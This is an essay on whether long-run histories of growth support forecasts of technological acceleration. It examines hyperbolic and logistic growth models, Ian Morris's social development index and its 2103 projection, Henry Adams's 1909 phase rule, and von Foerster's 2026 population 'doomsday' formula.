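# Whether long-run historical accounts of development support forecasts of technological acceleration

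## What it means for technological change to speed up

Technological acceleration is the idea that later eras of human history have brought more social and technological change in less time than earlier ones. Historians, demographers, economists and engineers have proposed versions of it. Most versions start from the same outline of history, in which people foraged for most of their existence, took up farming within the last 12,000 years or so, and began to industrialise about 250 years ago. Some of these writers also forecast how fast change would become, and a few included a specific year in their forecasts.

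A forecast based on that history depends on three separate claims, which writers often fail to distinguish. The first is that change was faster in later periods than in earlier ones. The second is that a lasting mechanism made it faster, and would have done so again if history had run a little differently. The third is that this mechanism will keep working, and strongly enough to support a prediction. Someone can accept the first claim and doubt the second, or accept both and still reject the forecast.

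In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Benjamin Garfinkel was confident that economic growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution. He found almost no evidence that this continued a much older trend, and thought a one-off transition explained the evidence at least as well. A one-off transition gives much weaker grounds for expecting another speed-up than a long-running trend would. By contrast, Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, describes a feedback loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. Karnofsky called the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with this loop.

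A feedback loop can stop even if it operated in the past. David Roodman points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that for most of history, better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep led to more people. In the last century or so, women in most of the world have had fewer children while living standards rose. The link from better technology to more people in Karnofsky's loop has therefore weakened, and anyone who forecasts from the loop has to explain what replaces that link.

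### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate of a quantity is the percentage by which it rises in a year. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double at its current growth rate. In July 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast that world output would grow by 3.0% that year, according to the Australian Industry Group (2026). An economy that kept growing at 3% a year would double in about 23 years, while one growing at 0.1% would take about 700 years.

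In the debate over long-run history, "speeding up" nearly always means that the growth rate itself has risen, so doubling times have shrunk. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, by Roodman's figures, whereas its earliest doublings must have taken millennia. Growth at a constant rate is exponential, with a constant doubling time. It is easy to confuse with acceleration because the yearly additions still get bigger. For example, an economy growing at 3% a year gains 3 when its output is 100 and 6 when its output is 200.

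### An equation for acceleration

One equation covers both cases:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of whatever is growing, dy/dt is how much it gains per year, and s is a constant that sets the overall speed. B, the scale exponent, determines how strongly the growth rate depends on size. Dividing both sides by y gives that rate, s·y^B.

Suppose a quantity Y grows at the rate sY^B, where s is positive. If B = 0, the growth rate is always s and growth is exponential. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, and growth is hyperbolic. Doubling the quantity doubles the growth rate if B = 1 and raises it by 46% if B = 0.55. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to world population in 1960, and Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated B at 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE.

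For B above 0, the solution is

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

where y₀ is the size at the start and t is the time elapsed. The bracket shrinks as time passes. When it hits zero, at t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B), the formula reaches infinity. That moment is the singularity date.

Suppose the first doubling takes 1,000 years and each later doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before it. With B = 1, the doublings last 1,000 years, 500, 250, 125 and so on. There are infinitely many of them, but their lengths add up to only 2,000 years. In general, the total is the length of the first doubling divided by (1 − 2^(−B)). For B = 0.55, that is about 3,150 years.

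| Size, as a multiple of the start | Years needed, B = 0 | Years needed, B = 0.55 | Years needed, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1,683 | 1,500 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 2,150 | 1,750 |
| 32 | 5,000 | 2,686 | 1,938 |
| 1,024 | 10,000 | 3,085 | 1,998 |
| Infinity | never | 3,155 | 2,000 |

With B = 1, the first thousandfold increase takes 1,998 years, and all later growth happens in the final two. A lower B spreads the growth out and delays the singularity, but even B = 0.1 produces one about 15,000 years after the start.

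Garfinkel mostly examined whether growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy, which is B = 1. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman objected that what matters is whether B exceeds 0, since any positive value sends the formula to infinity. Anders Sandberg (2009) surveyed many growth models in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and similarly concluded that even small increasing returns, where doubling every input more than doubles output, tend to produce radical growth. Roodman and Sandberg are right about the shape of the curve, but the exact value of B matters a great deal for predicting a date, as the bottom row of the table shows.

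The singularity date is a feature of the formula. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of AI systems that help build their successors, Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in that field expects a quantity to become infinite. A hyperbola may describe a process well for a while, until some limit that was negligible at the start dominates. One such limit, which Roodman names, is the time it takes to adopt inventions. The equation treats innovation as an endless series of infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly. With a delay at each step, the numbers become very large but not infinite.

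Growth rates can also keep rising without leading to a singularity, a date at which the quantity becomes infinite. Ord gives the example of something that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the quantity grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Even conclusive evidence that growth rates had risen for ten thousand years would therefore not by itself be a reason to fit a hyperbola rather than a curve that stays finite.

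### Why different curves look alike

Many things that grow exponentially at first later slow down and level off. The result is an S-curve. Its commonest version, the logistic curve, follows the equation

dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/L)

where k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is very nearly 1 and growth is all but exponential. At 1% of the ceiling the growth rate has fallen by only a hundredth. At half the ceiling it has fallen by half. This is the turning point, after which the yearly additions begin to shrink.

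Suppose three quantities start at 1 and initially grow by 0.05% a year. One follows an exponential, another a hyperbola with B = 1, and the third an S-curve with a ceiling of 100. After 200 years they stand at 1.105, 1.111 and 1.105. Estimates of ancient populations are far too imprecise to tell these apart. After 1,900 years, a century before its singularity date, the hyperbola has reached 20, while the exponential and the S-curve are both at 2.6. The S-curve falls well behind the exponential only much later, reaching 50 after about 9,100 years, when the exponential is close to 95.

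*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why forecasters so often get S-curves wrong. Early data show a lot about the initial growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the turning point. Some S-curves can even be constructed to be exactly exponential up to half their ceiling, so that even perfect early data would not help determine either one. In practice, a fitted curve tends to put the turning point close to the present. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, describes the same bias, in which the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows.

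Such forecasts have a poor record. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but production was still rising when Sandberg and colleagues wrote. A July 2020 paper predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October and that total infections worldwide would reach 14.12 million. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

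A recent case is the "time horizon" of AI systems, which the non-profit METR defines as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a system completes half the time. METR described its rise since 2019 as exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 leading systems and put its turning point at 6 June 2025. Their curve ran closer to the data than METR's exponential did, although the two fits minimised different kinds of error. They offered it as a plausible alternative, to show how fragile the exponential forecast was.

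A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the turning point, so the fitted ceiling cannot have been much above five hours. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, as The Decoder reported in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Even the lower bound of that interval is well above the ceiling. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replotted METR's series up to its last point in May 2026 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and the growth was still exponential.

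The S-curve failed here, but this does not prove that exponential growth will last, since an S-curve with a much higher ceiling would fit the same points. Good data can rule out particular curves. METR compared a straight line, a hyperbola and an exponential on systems released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. That comparison relied on precise release dates and repeated tests, whereas writers on the last ten thousand years have far less evidence to work with.

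### What to measure

"Development" has no natural unit, so everyone who charts it has to choose a stand-in. There are four main kinds.

Population is the simplest measure, but it leaves out how well people live and what they know how to do. Output, usually measured as gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year), leaves out whatever has no price and can miss improvements in goods. The series behind AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, for instance, omits what people gain from having a wider variety of things to buy. Roodman preferred output to population because he considered it a better guide to a society's capacity to innovate.

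A list of milestones includes only the events its compiler chose, and usually doesn't record how large each one was. In 1947 François Meyer argued for a law of acceleration from four dates that he saw as upswings in human development: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is roughly two-fifths of the one before. This pattern depends on which four dates he chose.

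Composite indices merge several measures into a single score, which has no unit independent of the weights and scale the compiler chose. Nguyen and Fithian make this point about an index from the research group Epoch AI, which covers many more AI tests than METR's time horizon but is harder to interpret. The choice of scale alone can determine the shape of the curve. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Anyone who finds exponential or hyperbolic growth in an index therefore has to justify the scale as well as the data.

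### The outside view

An outside view is a forecast based on how comparable cases turned out rather than on the details of the present case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that adding an outside view to a detailed "inside" forecast improves accuracy. Roodman treats the long history of growth as an outside view of the coming century, but he warns against relying on the label, because rival models of that history, with different implications, can equally be called outside views.

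## Histories in which early foundations set the later pace: Diamond and Morris

Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) tries to explain why Europeans conquered the Americas, Africa and Australia rather than the other way round. Diamond traces the answer to the wild plants and animals around people at the end of the last ice age. The book is the best-known version of the argument that early foundations make later change faster. The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris later measured that change over 16,000 years and projected it forward to 2103.

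### From food surplus to new inventions

The argument starts with food. Diamond estimates that an acre feeds 10 to 100 times as many farmers and herders as hunter-gatherers. Farmers also stay in one place, so they can store grain and keep things too heavy to carry between camps. They have children about every two years, while hunter-gatherers have them about every four. Villages grow, and the stored food supports smiths, soldiers, priests and officials who don't farm. Officials who collect taxes need records, and much of the earliest writing in Mesopotamia was bookkeeping. Written records also preserve people's knowledge after they die and help it spread further.

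Societies in contact can also copy each other's inventions instead of making them all themselves. Diamond argued that crops spread most easily east and west, because places at the same latitude have the same day length and often similar seasons. Eurasia stretches east to west, whereas the Americas run north to south. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys, and people in the Andes bred llamas that carried loads, but neither the wheel nor the llama spread to the other region.

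The last step is to combine existing technologies. Gutenberg's printing press combined paper, movable type, metalworking, oil-based ink and the screw press. Diamond contrasted it with the Phaistos disc, a clay disc from Crete usually dated to about 1700 BCE. Its maker used separate punches to stamp signs into the wet clay, which was a form of printing, but Crete had no paper, no suitable ink and few readers, and the technique did not spread.

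Diamond called technology "autocatalytic", meaning that each advance makes further advances easier, so the process speeds itself up. This fits both exponential and hyperbolic growth, so it doesn't settle whether the scale exponent, B, is zero or positive, and Diamond gave no figure for B.

Diamond did not think that technology always advances. Japan largely gave up making guns in the seventeenth century, China dismantled its ocean-going fleets in the fifteenth, and the isolated people of Tasmania lost tools they had once had.

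Economists have tested whether an early start still shows in modern incomes. In 2002 Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson found that, among countries Europeans had colonised, those that were richer in 1500 tend to be poorer now. They attributed this to the institutions that colonists set up. In 2010 Louis Putterman and David Weil worked out where the ancestors of each country's present population lived in 1500. Countries whose people descend from places with early farming and early states tend to be richer today, so the advantage seems to have moved with people rather than stayed with the land. Both studies compare countries with one another, and a country can keep its relative position whether the world as a whole is speeding up or slowing down.

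### Counting combinations

The sociologist William Ogburn had made the general argument in *Social Change* (1922). He held that people add inventions to their culture faster than they lose them, and that the more they have to invent with, the more they will invent. He compared the result to compound interest. He and Dorothy Thomas compiled a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both arrived at. Ogburn used the list as evidence that the existing stock of inventions matters more than individual genius.

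Counting the possible combinations suggests growth even faster than compound interest. A stock of n elements contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 elements give 45 pairs and 20 give 190. If a fixed share of all pairs produced something new each year, yearly additions would rise roughly with the square of the stock, which is hyperbolic growth with B = 1. The count rises faster still if larger combinations are included. Ten elements can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and 20 can form 1,048,555.

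In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018), Roger Koppl, Abigail Devereaux, Jim Herriot and Stuart Kauffman give larger combinations a smaller chance of working. Their model still produces a very long period of almost no growth, followed by explosive growth.

However, most combinations are useless, and someone has to find the good ones. Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) includes the cost of turning a possible idea into a working one. Early on, a shortage of ideas to combine holds growth back. Later, there are far more possible ideas than anyone can develop, and growth depends on the resources people put into developing them.

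Charles Jones reached a similar result by another route in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023). He treated each combination as a random draw in which high values are exponentially rarer than low ones. If the average draw is worth 1, the best of 45 draws is worth about 4.4 on average, and the best of 190 about 5.8. Doubling the elements from 10 to 20 therefore roughly quadruples the pairs, from 45 to 190, but improves the best one by only a third. If inventors could test combinations of every size, the same doubling would increase the number of combinations about a thousandfold but only raise the best value from 7.5 to 14.4. The best technology would then improve roughly in line with the number of elements, so if that number grew exponentially, so would technology.

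Patent records fit these models better than they fit the raw count of pairs. Hyejin Youn and three colleagues studied US patents from 1790 to 2010 and found that new technological building blocks had become much rarer. Inventors kept producing new combinations, but in steady proportion to the number of patents rather than to the far larger number of possible combinations. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, and two centuries in one country cannot represent all of history. Even so, anyone who predicts a singularity from the growth in possible combinations needs to explain why the number of useful ones would grow just as fast.

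### Morris's index of social development

Diamond and Ogburn had no measure of how fast societies had changed. Morris (2010) set out to supply one in *Social Development*, a technical companion to his book *Why the West Rules—For Now*. He defined social development as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done, and added that a higher score does not make people better or happier.

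In his account, "the West" means the societies that descend from early farming around the headwaters of the Tigris and Euphrates, and "the East" means those that descend from early farming between the Yellow and Yangzi rivers. At each date he scored only the most developed part, or core, of each region. The Western core was in Egypt and Mesopotamia for much of antiquity and in the United States by 2000. The Eastern core was in China before 1900, was Japan in 1900, and covered Japan and eastern China in 2000.

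The index has four traits:

- energy capture, the energy in food, fuel and raw materials that each person uses in a day
- organisation, measured by the size of the largest city
- war-making capacity
- information technology, which combines literacy with the means of storing and sending information

Whichever region ranked higher on a trait in 2000 got 250 points for it, and all other scores on that trait are proportional to that. For example, Americans captured about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day in 2000, so the West got 250 points for energy. The estimate for 1900 is 92,000 kilocalories, which gives 100 points. A region's total is the sum of its scores on the four traits.

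| Date | West | East | Energy's share of the Western total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4.4 | 4.4 | 100% |
| 4000 BCE | 11.0 | 7.6 | almost 100% |
| 1 BCE/CE | 43.3 | 34.2 | 78% |
| 700 CE | 28.5 | 38.9 | 96% |
| 1200 | 31.3 | 42.7 | 92% |
| 1700 | 41.0 | 45.3 | 85% |
| 1800 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 82% |
| 1900 | 170.2 | 71.1 | 59% |
| 2000 | 906.4 | 564.8 | 28% |

Energy capture makes up nearly all of Morris's total score for most of history, but not for the twentieth century. War-making and information technology account for two-thirds of the rise in the West's score between 1900 and 2000. On Morris's scoring, war-making increased fifty-fold and information technology nearly eighty-fold, while energy capture rose two and a half times. An index of energy alone would therefore show a much smaller rise in the twentieth century.

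In *Developing Scales of Development*, a review of the later book on the index, Currie (2014) objected that energy overwhelms the other traits, even though all are supposedly weighted equally. This happens because the index scales very different quantities in the same way. A forager captures about a sixtieth as much energy as a modern American, but the largest city of 4000 BCE was about a five-thousandth the size of Tokyo. Morris showed, however, that the East–West pattern remains if he takes logarithms of the scores before adding them.

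Morris weighted the traits equally, following the anthropologist Raoul Naroll, who in 1956 saw no obvious reason to favour one trait over another. Morris added that even a good reason for unequal weights today would not justify using them for 16,000 years. This is a fair defence of equal weights for judging which region led, but the growth rate of the total still depends on the weights.

### The hard ceilings

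Morris identified a "hard ceiling" at just over 30,000 kilocalories per person per day, which the West reached around 100 CE and the East around 1100. The Western score then fell by a third, from 43.3 to 28.5 in 700, and didn't pass its Roman peak until the eighteenth century. The Eastern score peaked at 42.7 in 1200 and had fallen to 36.5 by 1400. The West had an earlier, smaller decline, from 24.2 points in 1300 BCE to 22.3 in 1000 BCE.

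Farming societies faced this ceiling because they depended on plants and muscle for energy and had few ways of turning extra fuel or materials into extra food. When harvests improved, population tended to grow until it had used up the gain. British entrepreneurs broke through the ceiling in the eighteenth century, when they learned to turn the heat of burning coal into motion. Morris also held that development creates the forces that undo it, as when the Roman and Han Chinese empires set off migrations, wars, famines and plagues that helped to bring them down.

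Extrapolating Morris's index from 100 CE would have given poor forecasts for both 1700 and 2000. The Western score had been doubling about every 2,000 years since 4000 BCE. At that rate it would have reached about 74 by 1700 and 82 by 2000, but the actual scores were 41 and 906.

Morris described the whole series as exponential growth "with the exponent increasing", meaning that the growth rate has tended to rise. He saw the surge after 1800 as an extreme case of growth that was already thousands of years old. His own scores only partly support that view. The West's doubling time was about 7,500 years between 14,000 and 4000 BCE and about 2,000 years from then until 1 CE. For the next 1,700 years the West made no net progress, and the East grew at less than half its earlier rate. Then the West's doubling time fell to about 330 years in the eighteenth century, 57 in the nineteenth and 41 in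 the twentieth. A long acceleration should not include such a long slowdown just before its fastest phase. A one-off escape from the limits of farming, like the transition Garfinkel described, explains the slowdown more easily.

### The projection to 2103

Morris extended the twentieth-century trend and found that the East would catch up with the West in 2103, when both would have about 5,000 points. In The Daily Beast's *Ian Morris's Big Idea*, he called the assumption behind this "highly conservative", but thought the prediction highly unlikely to come true. He offered it to make people ask what might happen instead.

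The exact year depends on how growth within each century is calculated. Between 1900 and 2000, the Western total multiplied by 5.3 and the Eastern total by 7.9. If both keep growing at those rates, compounded yearly, the lines cross in about 2118. They cross in 2103 if the same multiples are used to calculate totals only for 2100 and 2200, and straight lines join those points. Other ways of extrapolating from the same century give very different years.

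| What stays the same as in 1900–2000 | West in 2100 | East in 2100 | East catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained per century | 1,643 | 1,059 | never |
| Growth rate of the total, compounding yearly | 4,826 | 4,488 | about 2118 |
| Growth of the total per century, with straight lines in between | 4,826 | 4,488 | 2103 |
| Growth rate of each trait, compounding yearly | about 33,100 | about 123,300 | about 2036 |

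The last row is absurd as a forecast, because nearly all of its Eastern total comes from information technology, whose score rose from 0.30 in 1900 to 189 in 2000. But projecting each trait separately is at least as faithful to the data as projecting their sum, and it moves the crossing forward by about 80 years.

The date is also sensitive to small errors in the scores. Morris thought his margin of error was probably under 10%. Raising the East's score for 2000 by 10% moves the yearly-compounding date to 2076, and lowering the score by 10% moves the date to 2196. The projection supports the claim that the East was gaining on the West in percentage terms, but it can't establish a date to within a century.

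Energy use per person, the trait Morris regarded as the foundation of all the others, has fallen in the United States, the country he used to measure the Western core in 2000. According to the US Energy Information Administration, it was about a fifth lower in 2023 than in 2000. This decline counts against the projection, but the projection could still hold, because information technology has advanced greatly and could more than offset the decline.

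### Transformation or collapse

The height of the projected scores surprised Morris more than the date. The West gained about 900 points between the last ice age and 2000, and reaching 5,000 would require gaining more than four times as many in a single century. In *Why the West Rules—For Now*, he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring either a transformation of humanity or a collapse worse than any before it, which he called "Nightfall". In *The Measure of Civilization*, a talk at the Carnegie Council, Morris (2013) described the century as a race between a shift of power to the East, a transformation of humanity and catastrophe.

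Morris reasons that change on this scale would leave little of human life as it is. He adds that the forces that broke earlier societies are still at work and now include nuclear weapons. The weak point in his argument is that it omits a third possibility, slower growth. If the Western total kept adding points as fast as it did in the twentieth century, it would reach about 1,640 in 2100. That would be a great deal of change, but it needn't end in either of Morris's outcomes. He has good historical reasons to expect disruption, but his claim that nothing in between is likely depends on the projected 5,000 points.

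In *#134* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), an interview for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Morris stressed that the projection holds only "other things being equal". He said the combination of genetics, nanotechnology and computing power was the development most likely to change what it means to be human.

A second interview with 80,000 Hours, in 2023, was partly about whether deep history points to an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up because AI systems help build better ones. Robert Wiblin asked Morris about another step up in growth like those that came with farming and industry. If world output grew by 10.5% a year instead of 3.5%, it would grow about 22,000-fold in a century. Morris replied that the historical record seemed to support the basic premise. He thought that the rate of acceleration has itself been accelerating, and that humanity as we know it will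 probably end within 100 years. He also warned that development has stagnated or fallen for centuries at a time.

Morris illustrated his method with a turkey that gets corn every morning and concludes that it always will, but is killed for Thanksgiving. The turkey should have looked for forces that could break the pattern. The story is a good argument against assuming that the future will resemble the present, but it applies equally to extending a trend from one century. Morris's case for a step up in growth rests on the long-run pattern, not on how AI systems work, so it makes such a step more plausible without showing that AI will cause it or when it will happen.

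### Whether the numbers can be trusted

Critics have also questioned the scores. Currie pointed out that Morris considered the size, weapons and effectiveness of armies when scoring war-making, but did not calculate the score directly from figures for them. Morris set some scores by comparing East with West, for instance by judging sixteenth-century Ming China against the Habsburg and Ottoman empires. This makes the index partly circular, because its purpose is to compare the two regions.

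Morris accepted that another researcher would get different numbers, and that he probably would too if he started again. He called the index "chainsaw art" and thought the useful question was how wrong it was. If he had overrated one region and underrated the other by 10%, the West would still have led for most of the period, with a long Eastern lead in the middle. Errors of 20% would destroy the pattern, but would also imply things no historian would accept, such as the East overtaking the West in 2003. Currie found much the same pattern in the populations of the largest cities, which he considered the most objective of the four measures.

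These checks make the broad comparison between East and West fairly solid. None of them tests the growth rate, because changing every score in a region by the same percentage does not affect its growth rate.

Currie's other objection was that a single number hides how change happened. Two societies can reach 40 points by different routes, and the leap after 1800 looks the same on the graph whether coal, institutions or culture caused it. Morris answered a related complaint, that the index dehumanises people, by saying that explaining why the West rules requires comparison and measurement. He thought that putting numbers on his judgements at least made them explicit enough to dispute. In *How Big Should Historians Think?*, the historian Kenneth Pomeranz (2011) judged Morris's book "not persuasive on most of its key points", though he thought it made some interesting contributions.

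### Direction and pace

Diamond's history predicts that farming comes before cities and cities before large states, and that regions with more useful species and easier exchange reach each stage first. These predictions about order hold up well, and they would hold up equally well if every step had taken twice as long. His account also allows the leading regions to change. Diamond thought the Fertile Crescent lost its head start partly because its people cut down the forests and wore out the soil. The Western core in Morris's index likewise moved from the Middle East to north-western Europe and then across the Atlantic, so early foundations did not determine how fast a region developed later.

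Ogburn's argument implies that inventions will become more frequent as the stock of existing inventions grows, unless something stops people from using it. Whether the stock grows at a steady or rising rate depends on how many combinations of inventions work and how many people are available to try them, and Ogburn measured neither.

Morris quantified the pace of development. But his explanation of change, in which lazy, greedy and frightened people look for easier, more profitable and safer ways of doing things, applies equally to 100 CE, 1100 and 1900. It explains why development tends to rise. The differences in speed between those dates came from limits on energy and the discovery of a way around them, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier scores.

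## Henry Adams's and Heinz von Foerster's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Morris's date of 2103 is decades away, but two older forecasts gave dates of 2025 and 2026. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams calculated when human thought would reach its limit, and one version of his calculation gave a date of about 2025. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a formula to world population estimates that predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026. Adams had hardly any data, whereas von Foerster's formula matched two thousand years of population estimates to within about 7%. Its failure is therefore more useful evidence about how far a close fit to past data supports a forecast.

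### Adams's law of acceleration

Adams set out his idea in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography. He measured the pace of society by the power people got from coal, which by his rough estimate had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold rise. By 1900 people were getting three to four times the power from each ton that they had got sixty years earlier, so the tonnage needed to rise only 16- to 21-fold, doubling every 14 or 15 years.

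Adams checked the rate against the power of ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could cross the Atlantic on a ship of 30,000 horsepower. Halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which was accurate enough for his purposes.

A constant ten-year doubling time gives only exponential growth. The acceleration came from Adams's guesses about earlier centuries. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, then, to save trouble, proposed a single rate for 1400 to 1800. He thought progress before 1400 was almost too slow to measure.

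As an alternative, Adams offered a "formula of squares", in which the force acting on society in each century is the square of the force in the century before. A force of 2 would grow to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. It would double once in the first century, twice in the second and four times in the third. This growth is faster than any exponential, but like Ord's example of steadily rising growth rates, it stays finite at every date. Adams chose squares because they were simple, and wrote that "any other formula would do as well".

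Adams expected that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. If power had kept doubling every decade, it would have grown 1,024-fold between 1900 and 2000. On Morris's estimates, energy capture per person in the Western core grew by a factor of two and a half over that century, while world population grew nearly fourfold. Together these make roughly a tenfold increase. Adams's trend had held for sixty years, but it overshot growth over the next hundred by a factor of about 100.

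### The square-root rule

Adams derived dates from the law in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay he finished on 1 January 1909. His brother Brooks published it in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919), after Henry's death. The essay's title refers to the chemist Willard Gibbs's phase rule, which applies to substances such as water that change abruptly from ice to liquid to steam at certain temperatures and pressures. Adams treated human thought as a substance that changes in the same way. In his version, "attraction" replaces pressure and "acceleration" replaces temperature, but he measured neither.

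Adams divided history into four phases. The religious phase lasted until about 1600, when Galileo, Bacon and Descartes opened the mechanical phase. The electric phase began in about 1900, around when radium was discovered. He expected an "ethereal" phase to follow, named after the ether, the medium that physicists then believed carried light.

Adams assumed that the average speed of thought in each phase is the square of its speed in the phase before, and concluded that each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous phase's length. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, so by this rule the religious phase before it had lasted 300², or 90,000, years. The table applies the rule to later phases. The first two rows are Adams's own versions, and the third uses 1870, when the dynamo came into use, which he thought a physicist might prefer as a date.

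| Mechanical phase | Electric phase | Ethereal phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1900 (300 years) | 17.3 years, to 1917 | 4.2 years, to 1921 |
| 1600–2000 (400 years) | 20 years, to 2020 | 4.5 years, to about 2025 |
| 1600–1870 (270 years) | 16.4 years, to 1886 | 4.1 years, to 1890 |

Adding a century to the mechanical phase lengthens the last phase by only about four months, an effect Adams called "negligible", but it moves the end of the last phase from 1921 to 2025. If the mechanical phase ended in 1870, thought would have reached its limit 19 years before Adams wrote the essay.

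A worse problem with the rule is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit, and nothing about human thought makes the year the right one. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years, so the electric phase would have ended in 1905. Three hundred years is also three centuries, whose square root is 1.73 centuries, so the phase would end in 2073.

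The rule doesn't produce an end date, because repeated square roots approach 1. After the ethereal phase would come phases of about 2 years, 1.4 years and 1.2 years, and then phases of about a year each for ever. Adams stopped in 1921 or 2025 because he had no phases left. He wrote that thinking in terms of ether meant thought thinking about itself, or pure mathematics and metaphysics.

Adams thought two outcomes were possible. Thought might settle into an indefinitely long stationary period, like the one the philosopher John Stuart Mill had foreseen for the economy. Or people could go on to control nature's forces on a cosmic scale, with results as surprising as water turning to steam. Because these outcomes are opposites, Adams's forecast gave a date but didn't specify what would happen.

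Adams presented the exercise as a guess, made for amusement, and left it to physicists to supply real values. His brother Brooks admitted that Adams loved paradox but thought him intensely serious about this philosophy. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) counts Adams among the forerunners of later writing on a technological singularity and says he predicted "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. That claim combines two separate passages. Adams used the phrase for the speed of thought in the twentieth century as a whole, and he considered a standstill just as possible at the end of the last phase.

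### Why more people might mean faster growth

Von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois, where Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot also worked. Biologists of the time usually assumed that a population's growth rate falls as crowding increases, because its members compete for food and predators find them more easily. The simplest version of this assumption gives a logistic S-curve, which fitted the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

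The three argued that people differ from flies because they can communicate. Animals that cannot communicate play a game against each other, in which one animal's gain is mostly another's loss. People can form coalitions until the whole population is in effect a single player with nature as its opponent. A larger coalition might be more versatile and better at overcoming hazards, so the population's growth rate could rise with its size. As evidence, they pointed to the growth of societies over recorded history, to cities, and to mass communication.

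They therefore let the growth rate increase as a power of the population. This is the same equation as dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), with population as y, and they estimated the scale exponent, B, from the data.

### The formula and the actual figures

A search of the literature produced 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, that seemed to be independent of each other. The best fit was

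N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. B is 1 divided by 0.99, or about 1.01, so the growth rate rises almost exactly in proportion to population. The authors gave a margin of 5.5 years either way for the singularity date and 0.009 for the exponent of 0.99.

Because B is very close to 1, the growth rate is roughly 1 divided by the number of years left. In 1960, with 66 years left, it was about 1.5%.

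The next table compares the formula with United Nations population figures for the middle of each year. The last UN figure is a projection.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN figure (billions) | UN figure relative to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% higher |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% higher |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 7% higher |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 12% lower |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 72% lower |
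| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 | 98% lower |

The formula stayed within about 12% of the real population for more than thirty years, but by 2020 it gave more than three and a half times the real figure.

Von Foerster's formula for world population was bound to fail before 2026 because it came to require impossible birth rates. The growth rate it predicted passed 5% a year in about 2007 and reached 15% in 2020. In the countries with the highest birth rates, annual births have seldom exceeded about 5% of the population, so after 2007 the world could hardly have kept up with the formula even if nobody had died.

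### How seriously the authors meant the date

The exact day, Friday 13 November 2026, was a joke. The estimated date of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but its margin of 5.5 years was too wide to identify a particular day. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The paper has other jokes. Run backwards, its formula puts the first human, a lone "Adam", 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. The paper also predicts that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". By its formula, the squeeze would have come very suddenly. In July 2026 there would have been about 9,000 people per square mile of land, a lower density than London's, and the world would have reached one person per square metre only about 11 hours before the singularity.

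TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, published in 1960, reported that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite, but wanted to draw attention to the trouble an ever-rising growth rate would cause. He and his colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. They mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

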